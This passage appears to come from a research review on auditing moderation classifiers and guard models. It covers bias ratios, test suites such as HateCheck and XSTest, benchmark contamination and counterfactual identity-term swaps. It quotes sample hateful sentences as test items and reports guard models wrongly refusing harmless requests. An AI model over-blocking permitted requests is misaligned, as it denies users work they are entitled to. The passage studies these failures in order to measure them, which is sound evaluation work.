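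OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men on generative AI texts is higher than its ratio of 2.19 for non-Christians on comments, but it applies to a much lower overall false positive rate. OpenAI wrongly flagged about 3% of the acceptable generative AI texts overall, so the ratio implies that it flagged about 15% of those about men. It wrongly flagged about 20% of the acceptable comments overall, which implies about 44% of those about non-Christians. One of Claude's results can't be converted this way. The paper gives an overall false positive rate of 60% on comments and a ratio of 1.97 for white people, which would imply an impossible rate of 118%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the ratio comes from a different calculation, such as an average over datasets.

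The 5.05 for men may also reflect violence in the films. To label the film and television texts cheaply, Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings: if a film was suitable for 13-year-olds, they counted its plot summary as acceptable. This method works much better for finding false positives than for finding misses, but many such films are violent. When the researchers read 50 of the generative AI texts that OpenAI had wrongly flagged, 29 involved violence. If films about men contain more fights, a violence filter will flag more of them even if mentions of men have no effect on its decisions.

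One of the study's seven datasets provides some evidence for this reading. It consists of short template phrases that differ only in the identity term. On those phrases, OpenAI's suppression ratio was 0 for men and 3.59 for LGBT people. So the high figure for men probably reflects what happens in the films, while for LGBT people the identity terms themselves seem to matter. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that their film and television data can't separate the two causes.

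The categories behind the false positives also differed by group, which a single toxicity score would not have shown. Services were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christians for hate, and texts about LGBT or straight people for sexual content.

### Why the rankings clash

Hartmann and colleagues rated OpenAI's endpoint as one of the two most consistent services, and it had the highest AUC on three of their four datasets. Google's did worst. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found OpenAI's service the least fair and Google's the fairest.

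Most of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Achara and Chhabra compared how often a service flagged texts about each group (demographic parity), regardless of whether the flags were correct. OpenAI's largest gap was 0.132, between comments about heterosexual people and comments about other sexual orientations. A second measure compared only comments that a separate language model classified as negative about the group, but a negative comment doesn't necessarily break a rule.

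A classifier that flags every comment has no gap between groups, and one that flags comments by coin toss has none on average. Achara and Chhabra used a coin-tossing classifier as their standard of fairness. Google's service labelled far more comments unsafe than the others did, which leaves less room for a difference between groups. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, Google's service flagged fewer comments and its fairness got worse, while Perspective's improved. Jigsaw recommends a cut-off of 0.7 or higher for Perspective, so the main comparison, at 0.5, tested it below the range Jigsaw recommends. For OpenAI, the researchers used the service's own flags, which depend on cut-offs OpenAI chose.

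The data differed too, even though both teams used comments released by Jigsaw. Hartmann and colleagues balanced their sample so that half the texts about each group were hateful. Achara and Chhabra did not report balancing theirs. If a larger share of their comments about gay people than about other groups were abusive, even an accurate classifier would show a gap in their study but not in Hartmann and colleagues' study. Achara and Chhabra also merged all groups other than the majority into one, so "not white" covers Asian, Black and Latino people together. If a service flags too much about one of these groups and too little about another, the errors can cancel out.

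Category names also complicate these tests, especially for Google, whose service returns 16 categories, including finance, politics, health, and religion and belief. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any category scored at least 0.5. By that rule, a polite comment about taxes could count as unsafe, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the categories may be unrelated to safety. Proebsting and colleagues also used the highest score in any category. Part of Google's apparent suppression of non-Christian texts came from the religion category, where a high score may only mean that the text is about religion. Hartmann and colleagues used only relevant categories and still found that Google flagged far too much, so irrelevant categories can't fully explain the excess flagging.

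Finally, the two teams may not have tested the same model. Hartmann and colleagues list OpenAI's version as text-moderation-001, while Achara and Chhabra list text-moderation-007. OpenAI has also added categories since both audits. But both results could be true of a single version, because a service can rank hateful texts better than its competitors and still flag comments about gay people more often than comments about straight people. The ranking result matters more to a website choosing a filter if its main worry is missed hate. Someone worried about discrimination would want error rates for each group, which demographic parity doesn't provide.

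### Familiar texts and real traffic

Another drawback of public datasets is that the developer can use them too. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. *Watching the Watchers* also reports a suspicion that Amazon had trained on Jigsaw's comments, because its accuracy on them was 92%, far above its results elsewhere. A high score on a well-known dataset may therefore be weak evidence of performance on texts the developer has never seen, though a low score is harder to dismiss.

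Test sets also contain far more hate than ordinary traffic does. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that, on real tweets in every language it covered, fully automatic moderation would either remove large amounts of acceptable content or leave up a substantial share of the hate. The scores were still useful for deciding what people should review first, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A service that looks unusable for automatic moderation in a labelled test might still do quite well at sorting a queue for human moderators.

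Nearly all of this work concerns text. In November 2026, *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* noted that fairness audits of moderation still covered only text, although many posts now combine words with an image or video. The audits by Hartmann, Achara, Shukla and their co-authors were also limited to English.

### Whose labels count

In these audits, an error is a disagreement between the classifier and the people who labelled the test set. How much that matters depends on how much people disagree with one another. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Several people judged each comment, so the study could compare different groups' responses to the same text. After adjusting for age, education and politics, Chen and Lee estimated that the chance of a person wanting a comment removed was 39%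 for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33% for women and 30% for men.

These differences are modest, but together they affect how well moderation protects each group. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the respondents and calculated how much each team would reduce the toxicity that different groups perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even when the team matched the US population, Black and LGB (lesbian, gay and bisexual) users got the least protection, because one randomly chosen team member decided each comment and that person seldom belonged to either group.

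Chen and Lee simulated moderation rather than audits, and their respondents gave personal opinions instead of applying a platform's rules. Still, the same thing can happen to a test set. If nine tenths of the annotators are men, a classifier can get an excellent score while leaving up comments that most women would remove. Adding more annotators of the same kind would make the labels more consistent but wouldn't change this.

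Auditors often leave out comments that annotators disagree about, as Hartmann and colleagues did when they required at least three annotators to agree. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it removes the comments on which a classifier's effective policy is hardest to guess. Some of the remaining labels are still doubtful. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors for the third experiment, they thought 13% of Perspective's false positives were hateful after all.

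Shukla and colleagues labelled one of their datasets, SBIC, differently, counting a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive. They counted all other posts as acceptable, including those that most annotators had found offensive, so some of AutoMod's "false positives" on SBIC may be correct. Its misses are stronger evidence of error, since it blocked only 19% of the posts that every annotator had found offensive. That share fell further when the researchers relaxed the standard for counting a post as hateful.

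Shukla and colleagues partly address whether AutoMod is simply applying a different policy from the annotators. They gave seven language models Twitch's community guidelines and asked them to judge 10,000 of the same texts. The models agreed with the labels better than AutoMod did, so the labels can't be wildly at odds with Twitch's written rules.

They also ran a small test based directly on those rules. Twitch says it allows some otherwise forbidden words in an empowering or affectionate sense "when such intent is clear." The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A few of the sentences are debatable, and 20 phrases cover very little of a long policy.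 But anyone can compare these results with Twitch's own rule, without trusting the annotators of an unrelated dataset.

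## How can a list of behaviours map the rules a classifier follows?

Shukla and colleagues tested one sentence of a long policy by trying 20 phrases on Twitch. To test more of a policy, an auditor can list the behaviours it requires and write a few short texts for each. Researchers call the list a behavioural taxonomy and each set of texts a functional test. One test might check whether a classifier catches threats phrased as questions, and another whether it lets people quote an insult to report it.

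This gives more specific results than an ordinary labelled dataset. The false positive rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured on HateXplain, for instance, don't show which kinds of acceptable post are wrongly flagged. If a classifier flags most of a set of only quoted insults, the auditor knows what it gets wrong and can predict some of its future mistakes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrows its approach from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without reading its code. Its method, CheckList, is a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test. The simplest type is a set of short texts with known answers. The other two alter a text, either in a way that shouldn't affect the output or in a way that should move it in a known direction. These two types need no labels,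 because the auditor only compares the outputs before and after the change. For example, adding "you idiot" to a comment should never lower its harassment score, whether or not the original comment broke a rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial services that rate text as positive or negative. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services were wrong every time, and Google's was wrong 90% of the time. In a user study, specialists with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as specialists without it.

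### From a policy to test cases

A grid for content moderation needs different dimensions. A workable choice is the category of harm, the use of language, the target and the form.

Under a policy against hate speech, a text can use hateful words to attack someone, quote an attack, argue against one (which researchers call counter-speech) or reclaim a slur, or it can describe a group neutrally. Members of a group reclaim a slur by using it for themselves with pride or affection. With these five uses, seven target groups and four forms (a plain statement, a question, slang and a deliberate misspelling), the grid has 5 × 7 × 4 = 140 cells. Five texts per cell make 700 texts for this category. In other categories many cells stay empty because some uses don't apply, such as reclaiming in the case of bomb-making instructions.

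Before sending anything to the classifier, the auditor writes down the verdict the stated policy requires for each cell. If the policy doesn't cover a case, perhaps jokes, the auditor leaves the verdict blank and records what the classifier does. Results in those cells can't count as errors, but they may reveal more about the effective policy than results in the easy cells.

The texts should be minimal, meaning short, unambiguous and different from a neighbouring text in only one respect. "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" differ in one word. If a classifier flags both, the feeling expressed probably has less influence than it should. (Changing only the group named is a related method with problems of its own.)

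### One word in four uses

SLUR stands for the same slur for gay men throughout this example. The last text is a control that attacks gay men without the slur.

| Use | Text | Rule against the word | Rule against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Get out of our town, SLUR. | flag | flag |
| Counter-speech | Never call my brother a SLUR again. | flag | allow |
| Reclaimed slur | Happy Pride from your favourite SLUR. | flag | allow |
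| Description | SLUR is an insult for gay men. | flag | allow |
| Attack without the slur | Gay men are vermin. | allow | flag |

Both rules flag the attack with the slur, so only the counter-speech, the reclaimed slur and the description help tell them apart. The control matters because a website might ban both the word and any attack on gay men. That website's classifier should flag all five texts, whereas a plain word list would not flag the control.

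Real results are usually less clear. Suppose a classifier flags everything except the description. It may distinguish discussing a word from using it, or it may only have learned that sentences structured like dictionary entries are harmless. To find out, the auditor can test it on twenty descriptions that are structured differently.

Scores also help, because they can show differences that the classifier's labels hide. Suppose the four texts with the slur score 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.97. Then how the word is used makes almost no difference. If they instead score 0.97, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.55, the classifier does distinguish the uses, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. A website could fix the second classifier by raising the threshold, but not the first.

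These results show which rule would predict the classifier's verdicts on similar texts, but they don't prove that the classifier contains such a rule. Reclaimed slurs are also hard to classify in principle, because the same sentence can be affectionate from one speaker and insulting from another, and most classifiers receive only the text.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of this kind for English hate speech. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. One interviewee said that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to call it out, so the suite tests counter-speech. The researchers chose 29 behaviours from 59 candidates: 18 kinds of hate and 11 kinds of harmless text that resembles hate. They left out behaviours that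 depend on context outside the text and those that people disagree about, such as humour.

Most of the cases come from templates that the researchers filled with the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators judged each of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases made from the same templates. That left 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 non-hateful ones, for a total of 3,728.

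They then tested Perspective's "identity attack" score (with a cut-off of 0.5), a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and two copies of BERT trained on different public collections of tweets. The table shows the share of cases each classifier flagged in seven of the 29 tests.

| Test | Hateful? | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | yes | 100% | 5% | 87% | 76% |
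| Hate with a slur | yes | 66% | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| Reclaimed slurs | no | 72% | 82% | 60% | 67% |
| "No … deserves to die" and similar | no | 96% | 4% | 87% | 88% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | no | 84% | 20% | 73% | 67% |
| Neutral mention of a group | no | 16% | 0% | 79% | 41% |
| Harmless swearing | no | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Overall, Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but classified only 48.2% of the non-hateful ones correctly. The two BERT models classified 63.2% and 60.2% of all cases correctly, below the 68.8% that a classifier would have scored by flagging everything.

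SiftNinja's results look very much like those of a filter that matches a list of slurs. It caught 9% of the hateful cases but flagged most of the reclaimed slurs. It also flagged 20 of 30 harmless sentences that used a potential slur in another sense, such as "queer" meaning "odd".

Perspective is harder to describe. It classified swearing almost perfectly, so it wasn't just matching rude words. Its results on negated hate and counter-speech would fit a rule that flags any group named near a hostile phrase, even when the rest of the sentence changes the meaning. But it also flagged 46% of positive statements, such as "I love" followed by a group, which that rule doesn't predict. Perspective flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of three slurs but only 7 of 30 reclaimed uses of two others, a difference an auditor would miss by reporting only the overall rate of 72%.

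The cut-off of 0.5 is below the range Jigsaw recommends, so Perspective may look somewhat stricter here than it was in practice.

Functional tests can find an error without showing what caused it. Röttger and colleagues could compare the two BERT models, which have the same architecture, because they had trained both themselves. One model flagged neutral mentions of a group almost twice as often as the other, so the training data must matter a great deal. For Perspective, they could only say that poor results might come from gaps in the data or from the model's design.

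### Other languages and more natural sentences

The tests don't carry over directly into other languages. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers rewrote the cases in ten languages instead of translating them. They dropped reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages, and added tests for tricks such as writing Arabic in Latin letters. The finished set has 36,582 cases covering 34 behaviours.

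The researchers trained a model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts and ran it on all ten languages. It correctly allowed only 10% of the Arabic counter-speech that quoted hate, and only 22% in Portuguese, a language it was trained on. More examples in a language evidently don't fix this error unless they include people quoting hate to oppose it. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to a Hindi version of the suite, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

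Another criticism of template sentences is that they don't sound like anything people post. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HateCheck*, asked GPT-3.5 to write cases for 24 of the behaviours and used a second model to discard those that didn't fit, which left 4,731 of 5,874. They compared the two suites on HateBERT, a BERT model adapted to abusive language. HateBERT did noticeably worse on the new cases for 10 of the 13 kinds of hate, and worse on the old cases for only one. It caught over 90% of the cases for most kinds of blunt insult in HateCheck, but it missed "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure." On harmless texts, HateCheck's templates mostly caused more false alarms than the new cases. Templates can therefore overstate how well a classifier catches hate and understate how well it leaves harmless text alone.

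Jin and colleagues also measured naturalness by how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an older language model. This is weak evidence, since text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another. The generated cases also contain errors that people would probably have avoided. One case labelled non-hateful calls for all heterosexuals to be "eradicated", and another meant to show a reclaimed slur contains no slur. An expert judged that only 89% of a sample tested the intended behaviour, so an auditor should still read generated cases before using them.

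### Tests for guard models

Guard models need other tests because they mostly judge requests and answers, not posts. The best-known test of over-blocking is XSTest. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes it as 250 safe prompts of ten types, with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces a guard called Arbiter and reports a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest, or 12 of the 250 safe prompts.

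Other guards do worse. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its own guard wrongly flagged an average of 6% to 15% of requests across XSTest and a similar set, OR-Bench, while a competitor called SIREN flagged 22%. On ordinary harmless requests, the PGuard averages were 3.7% to 5.1%. XSTest and OR-Bench are deliberately difficult, so their error rates don't represent the rate that users experience. Developers also benefit when these comparisons favour their own guards.

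*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compared 33 systems from 17 developers. Its test of requests used 300 harmless prompts and 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. The leader, Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. By the rule of three, no errors in 300 prompts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1%. More importantly, *BELLS-O* excluded borderline content, so its results show that good guards rarely block plainly innocent requests, but not how they treat quotations, fiction or reclaimed slurs.

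### Same category, different rule

An auditor also has to decide which categories of harm to put in the grid. The closest thing to a common standard is the taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the consortium's benchmark. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 categories based on MLCommons' work, while OpenAI's endpoint has 13 categories and ShieldGemma has 4.

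Systems can use the same name for a category but apply different rules. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) sets out how four systems define hate. The last column applies each definition literally to a greeting between Black friends that contains a reclaimed racial slur.

| System | What counts as hate | The greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content that demeans or dehumanizes people for sensitive personal characteristics | Allowed |
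| OpenAI's endpoint | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate based on characteristics such as race | Probably allowed |
| ShieldGemma | Content that targets protected attributes, including racial slurs, though positive references to a group are allowed | Unclear |
| WildGuard | The category has no definition | Unknown |

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't report which category a text falls under. An auditor who compared the four systems' "hate" results would be comparing four different rules.

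People who merge such taxonomies run into the same problem. A table in *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a multilingual moderation model, maps OpenAI's "hate" category to hate. It also maps "Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice", a category from the BeaverTails dataset, to hate, but maps BeaverTails' "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" to insults. Matching categories by name would have put "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" under hate.

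How a taxonomy divides up harm also affects average scores. Waibl and colleagues rejected some existing taxonomies because they had several entries for cyber attacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment into a single entry. A guard that is good at detecting cyber attacks would get an inflated average from such a list.

The same caution applies to HateCheck's labels. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful because capitalists aren't a protected group. If a website bans all threats, its classifier should flag the sentence, but HateCheck would count that as an error. Auditors can fix this by relabelling the test cases to match the operator's stated policy.

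Chance and Chang then tested the four systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system's verdicts reliably matched theirs, and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. This fits the failures on reclaimed slurs in HateCheck, but two features of the study weaken the evidence. The annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, information that a classifier given only the text doesn't have. The study also counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though the model might have flagged the post for sexual content.

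### Policies supplied in the prompt

When a guard model takes a written policy as input, an auditor may know the exact wording of the policy but not whether the model applies it. To test this, the auditor can keep the content fixed and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this by pairing an image with two policies that require opposite verdicts. A guard gets credit only if it is right under both, so one that ignores the policy and always gives the same answer scores zero.

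*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that uses text. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies, and the guard must name exactly the rules that each conversation breaks. At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 independent rules, and the conversation breaks five or six of them. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. The hardest level rewrites everything in invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already treats as unsafe. The table shows how often each system named all the broken rules and no others.

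| System | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 was the best overall of the ten general-purpose models in the study. The scoring is so harsh that, if errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time would get the whole set right only about half the time. Some apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, since language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the answers. Experts agreed with the labels on more than 90% of the samples they reviewed.

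Neither point explains the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% when policies contain exceptions. The same model scored 42.3% when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged. So it could apply many of the exceptions but couldn't keep track of them in a full policy. A deployer might publish an exception such as "do not flag slurs that members of the group use for themselves" and paste it into a long prompt, where it might have little effect.

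In a related result, Chance and Chang found that only systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and that adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. This is a good reason to test a guard's verdicts rather than rely on its explanations.

Zhang and colleagues examined the mistakes on independent rules and found that models often matched keywords regardless of who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed. Perspective made the same kind of mistake in 2020, although the error rates aren't comparable with HateCheck's.

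### What a pass is worth

As with any sample of texts, a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Perspective flagged all 133 of HateCheck's direct threats, but these probably come from 19 templates filled with seven group names, since 133 is 19 × 7. If they count as only 19 independent texts, the 95% upper bound on Perspective's miss rate for such threats is about 15%, compared with about 2% for 133 independent texts. Röttger and colleagues make the same general point about passes, and recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts, not instead of them.

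A suite also tests only for the failures its authors thought of. The interviews for HateCheck partly addressed this, because the interviewees had seen moderation go wrong in ways that researchers might not have guessed. Language models can also help. GPT-3.5 produced arguments that appeared in neither HateCheck nor the prompts, for example that trans people are "against the natural order". An auditor can also read the classifier's errors on a random sample of real posts and write a test for each new kind. These remedies make the list longer but not complete, and a published suite doesn't keep up with changes in slang.

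### Public tests and secret training data

A developer can train on HateCheck without disclosing it, as with other public datasets. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT models on part of the suite and tested them on the rest. The models passed easily, and even improved on behaviours left out of training if it had included related ones. But when the researchers held back a whole class of behaviours, such as everything involving negation, accuracy on that class didn't improve, and the models got worse at judging real tweets.

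One tweet begged for a scholarship, with a space typed between every letter. Before training on HateCheck, a model gave this harmless tweet a 98% chance of being harmless, and afterwards 1%. Every HateCheck text with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the model had learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. Training on the suite could therefore raise a classifier's HateCheck score while making it worse at classifying other text.

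An auditor usually can't tell from a high score whether the test examples were in the classifier's training data. Membership inference, a statistical test for whether particular examples were used in training, addresses this directly but has its own difficulties. Writing new test cases is simpler. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a gap of 57.2 percentage points between results on public benchmark prompts and on new ones, and suggests overfitting or contamination as the cause, though the new prompts might also have been harder. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranks chat models by how rarely they refuse harmless questions. Replacing static tests with newly generated ones moved models by an average of 2.65 places, which could reflect contamination, different content, or both.

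Auditors can rule out a difference in difficulty by writing all the cases at once, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. If a later version of the classifier does much better on the public half than on the private half, its developer most likely trained it on the public cases or close copies of them.

Fresh cases can have a hidden bias too, if a language model writes them. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful content and won by a wide margin. A Mistral model had also written the synthetic prompts. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the prompts had a recognisable style, so they had a model from outside the comparison paraphrase them. The small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. An auditor who uses a language model to write tests should therefore choose one unrelated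 to the classifier. Even private cases remain useful only for a limited time, because the operator of a commercial service receives every text the auditor submits and could keep it and train on it.

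## Does the verdict change when only the group named changes?

A labelled test set usually can't show whether a classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims because of the word "Muslim" or because of something else in the comments. To find out, an auditor can replace the group named in a sentence with another group, send both versions to the classifier and compare the results. This method is called counterfactual probing, and the two versions are called a counterfactual pair.

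Suppose "My Christian neighbours are having a party" scores 0.12 for hate, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scores 0.36 (both numbers are invented). The counterfactual token fairness score is the score for the text naming the dominant group minus the score for the text naming the marginalised group:

0.12 − 0.36 = −0.24

A negative value means the version about the marginalised group scores as more harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier allows both sentences, so neither a user nor an auditor who sees only verdicts would notice the difference. At 0.3, it flags only the sentence about Muslims.

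If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the changed word caused the entire difference between the pair's scores. The pair doesn't show which score is wrong, or why the model reacts to the word. *Position* (2026) warns that paired prompts to generative models, whose output can vary at random, are only informative if the auditor controls that randomness. With a commercial service, an auditor can send each version several times, alternating between them in case the operator updates the model partway through.

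Pairs also save work, because measuring the gap requires no labels and each sentence serves as its own comparison. Suppose that changing the group's name switches the classifier's verdict from allowed to flagged on 6% of comments, and from flagged to allowed on 1%. By the standard formula for paired data, an auditor needs about 220 pairs to detect this net difference of five percentage points, compared with the 680 comments per group needed to tell 15% from 10% without pairs.

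### From templates to real comments

The best-known test sentences come from Jigsaw. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues reported that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia discussions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man", and traced this to imbalances in the training data. To measure the problem, they wrote templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and filled the blanks with 51 identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in false positive rate between terms must come from the terms themselves.

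Dixon and colleagues summarised the differences by adding up how far each term's error rate was from the overall rate. If the overall false positive rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the total is 10 percentage points. This total grows with the number of terms, so an auditor can't use it to compare tests that use different numbers of terms.

Template sentences are short and artificial. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) instead took 4,000 real comments from Facebook, Reddit and a fitness forum, and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in each with the names of controversial public figures. For a typical comment, the highest and lowest toxicity scores across the names differed by a little over 0.10. Scores for some simple sentences varied more. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90,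 while "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

Small changes in score can still change many verdicts if many comments score near the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues took all the comments the classifier flagged before or after a swap and calculated what share it flagged in only one of the two cases. The result was between 10% and 40%, depending on the threshold. They describe this as roughly the share of toxic-labelled comments whose label could flip, but the measure counts changes in both directions. If a classifier flags ten comments before the swap, and nine of those plus a new one afterwards, the measure is 2/11, or 18%, although only one of the original ten changed.

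The term "counterfactual token fairness" comes from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018). Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They averaged the absolute differences between versions of a sentence, which keeps opposite effects from cancelling out. If one pair differs by −0.20 and another by +0.20, the signed average is zero and the absolute average is 0.20. However, the absolute average doesn't show which group does worse, and any random noise in the scores will inflate it, so it makes sense to report both averages.

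Garg and colleagues also tried to remove the gap. One method, called blindness, replaced every identity term on a list with the same placeholder, so the classifier could not tell which group a text mentioned. The gap for those terms fell to zero, but "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" now both scored 0.61, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both harmless sentences. For terms that weren't on the list, the average gap on harmless comments barely changed, from 0.091 with the original classifier to 0.090 with blindness. An operator who knew which words an auditor swaps could therefore get a perfect result on those words while leaving the gap for other words almost unchanged.

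### Five commercial services

The second experiment in *Lost in Moderation* applied this method to the same five services as the first. Hartmann and colleagues drew up 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "women" and "men". They used them to make 25,738 synthetic sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates, and 9,190 natural pairs from the posts in HateXplain. (Their earlier report, *Watching the Watchers*, gives the same two counts but says the natural sentences came from another dataset, MegaSpeech, so one of the two descriptions may be wrong.)

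The table shows the average score across the services for one harmless sentence, "Being ___ is fun".

| Marginalised group | Score | Dominant group | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | +0.02 |
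| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | +0.12 |

Over the full set of sentences, the strongest negative bias was against terms for LGBTQIA+ people, and it appeared in every service and sample. The mean was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, so publishing only the broader figure would have hidden the worst case. Biases against terms for women and Black people were fairly small. Amazon's service had the strongest negative bias overall, against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's appeared to be the least biased.

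Terms for Asian people had little negative bias, and terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than their "white" counterparts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the developers had too few examples of hate against these groups, which would also explain why the services often miss such hate. In the table, however, "Being Asian is fun" scores slightly higher than "Being Female is fun", and the difference for Asian people is positive only because "Being White is fun" scores 0.33. The services may instead be reacting to "White" in a sentence that sounds like racial pride. If so, the positive difference is weak evidence of how they treat texts about Asian people.

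Some of the samples are also very small, despite the large totals. The 25,738 synthetic pairs come from 1,514 sentences, each used with 17 terms, so half of the 34 terms don't appear in the templates. Nine of the 17 terms used refer to LGBTQIA+ people and none to disabled people. Of the natural pairs, 4,140 concern Muslims, but 97% of those are hateful, which leaves about 120 acceptable ones. Only 45 natural pairs concern Latinx people, and about 11 of those are acceptable.

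### Smaller gaps on hateful text

Differences were mostly smaller on hateful sentences than on harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the upper limit on scores. The effect of this limit is easier to see with odds, which are the score divided by one minus the score. In the invented example, replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raises the odds about fourfold, from 0.14 to 0.56. If the same swap also quadruples the odds in a hateful sentence that scores 0.95, the score rises only to 0.99. The difference shrinks from −0.24 to −0.04, even though the swap multiplies the odds by the same amount. An auditor who has scores can avoid this distortion by comparing odds. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.48 between a comment's original score and the size of the change after a swap.

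The gap isn't always smaller for toxic text. For Garg and colleagues' original classifier, the average gap on synthetic sentences was 0.180 for non-toxic text and 0.061 for toxic text, as expected given the upper limit on scores. On real comments, it was 0.140 for non-toxic text and 0.241 for toxic text, at least for the 35 terms they used to train their fairer models. The gap was probably larger for real toxic comments because many are toxic only because of the identity term, so nothing else pushes their scores towards the limit.

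### Google and texts about Muslims

Google's service had performed very badly on labelled texts about Muslims, so Hartmann and colleagues expected a large negative difference when they swapped the terms, but they didn't find one. They suggest that other words in the texts, such as "Islam" or indirect references to Muslims, may have caused the errors. This is possible even though their list pairs "Islam" with "Christianity", because the templates contain only one of the four Muslim terms, and nearly all the natural sentences about Muslims are hateful. Differences tend to be small in hateful sentences.

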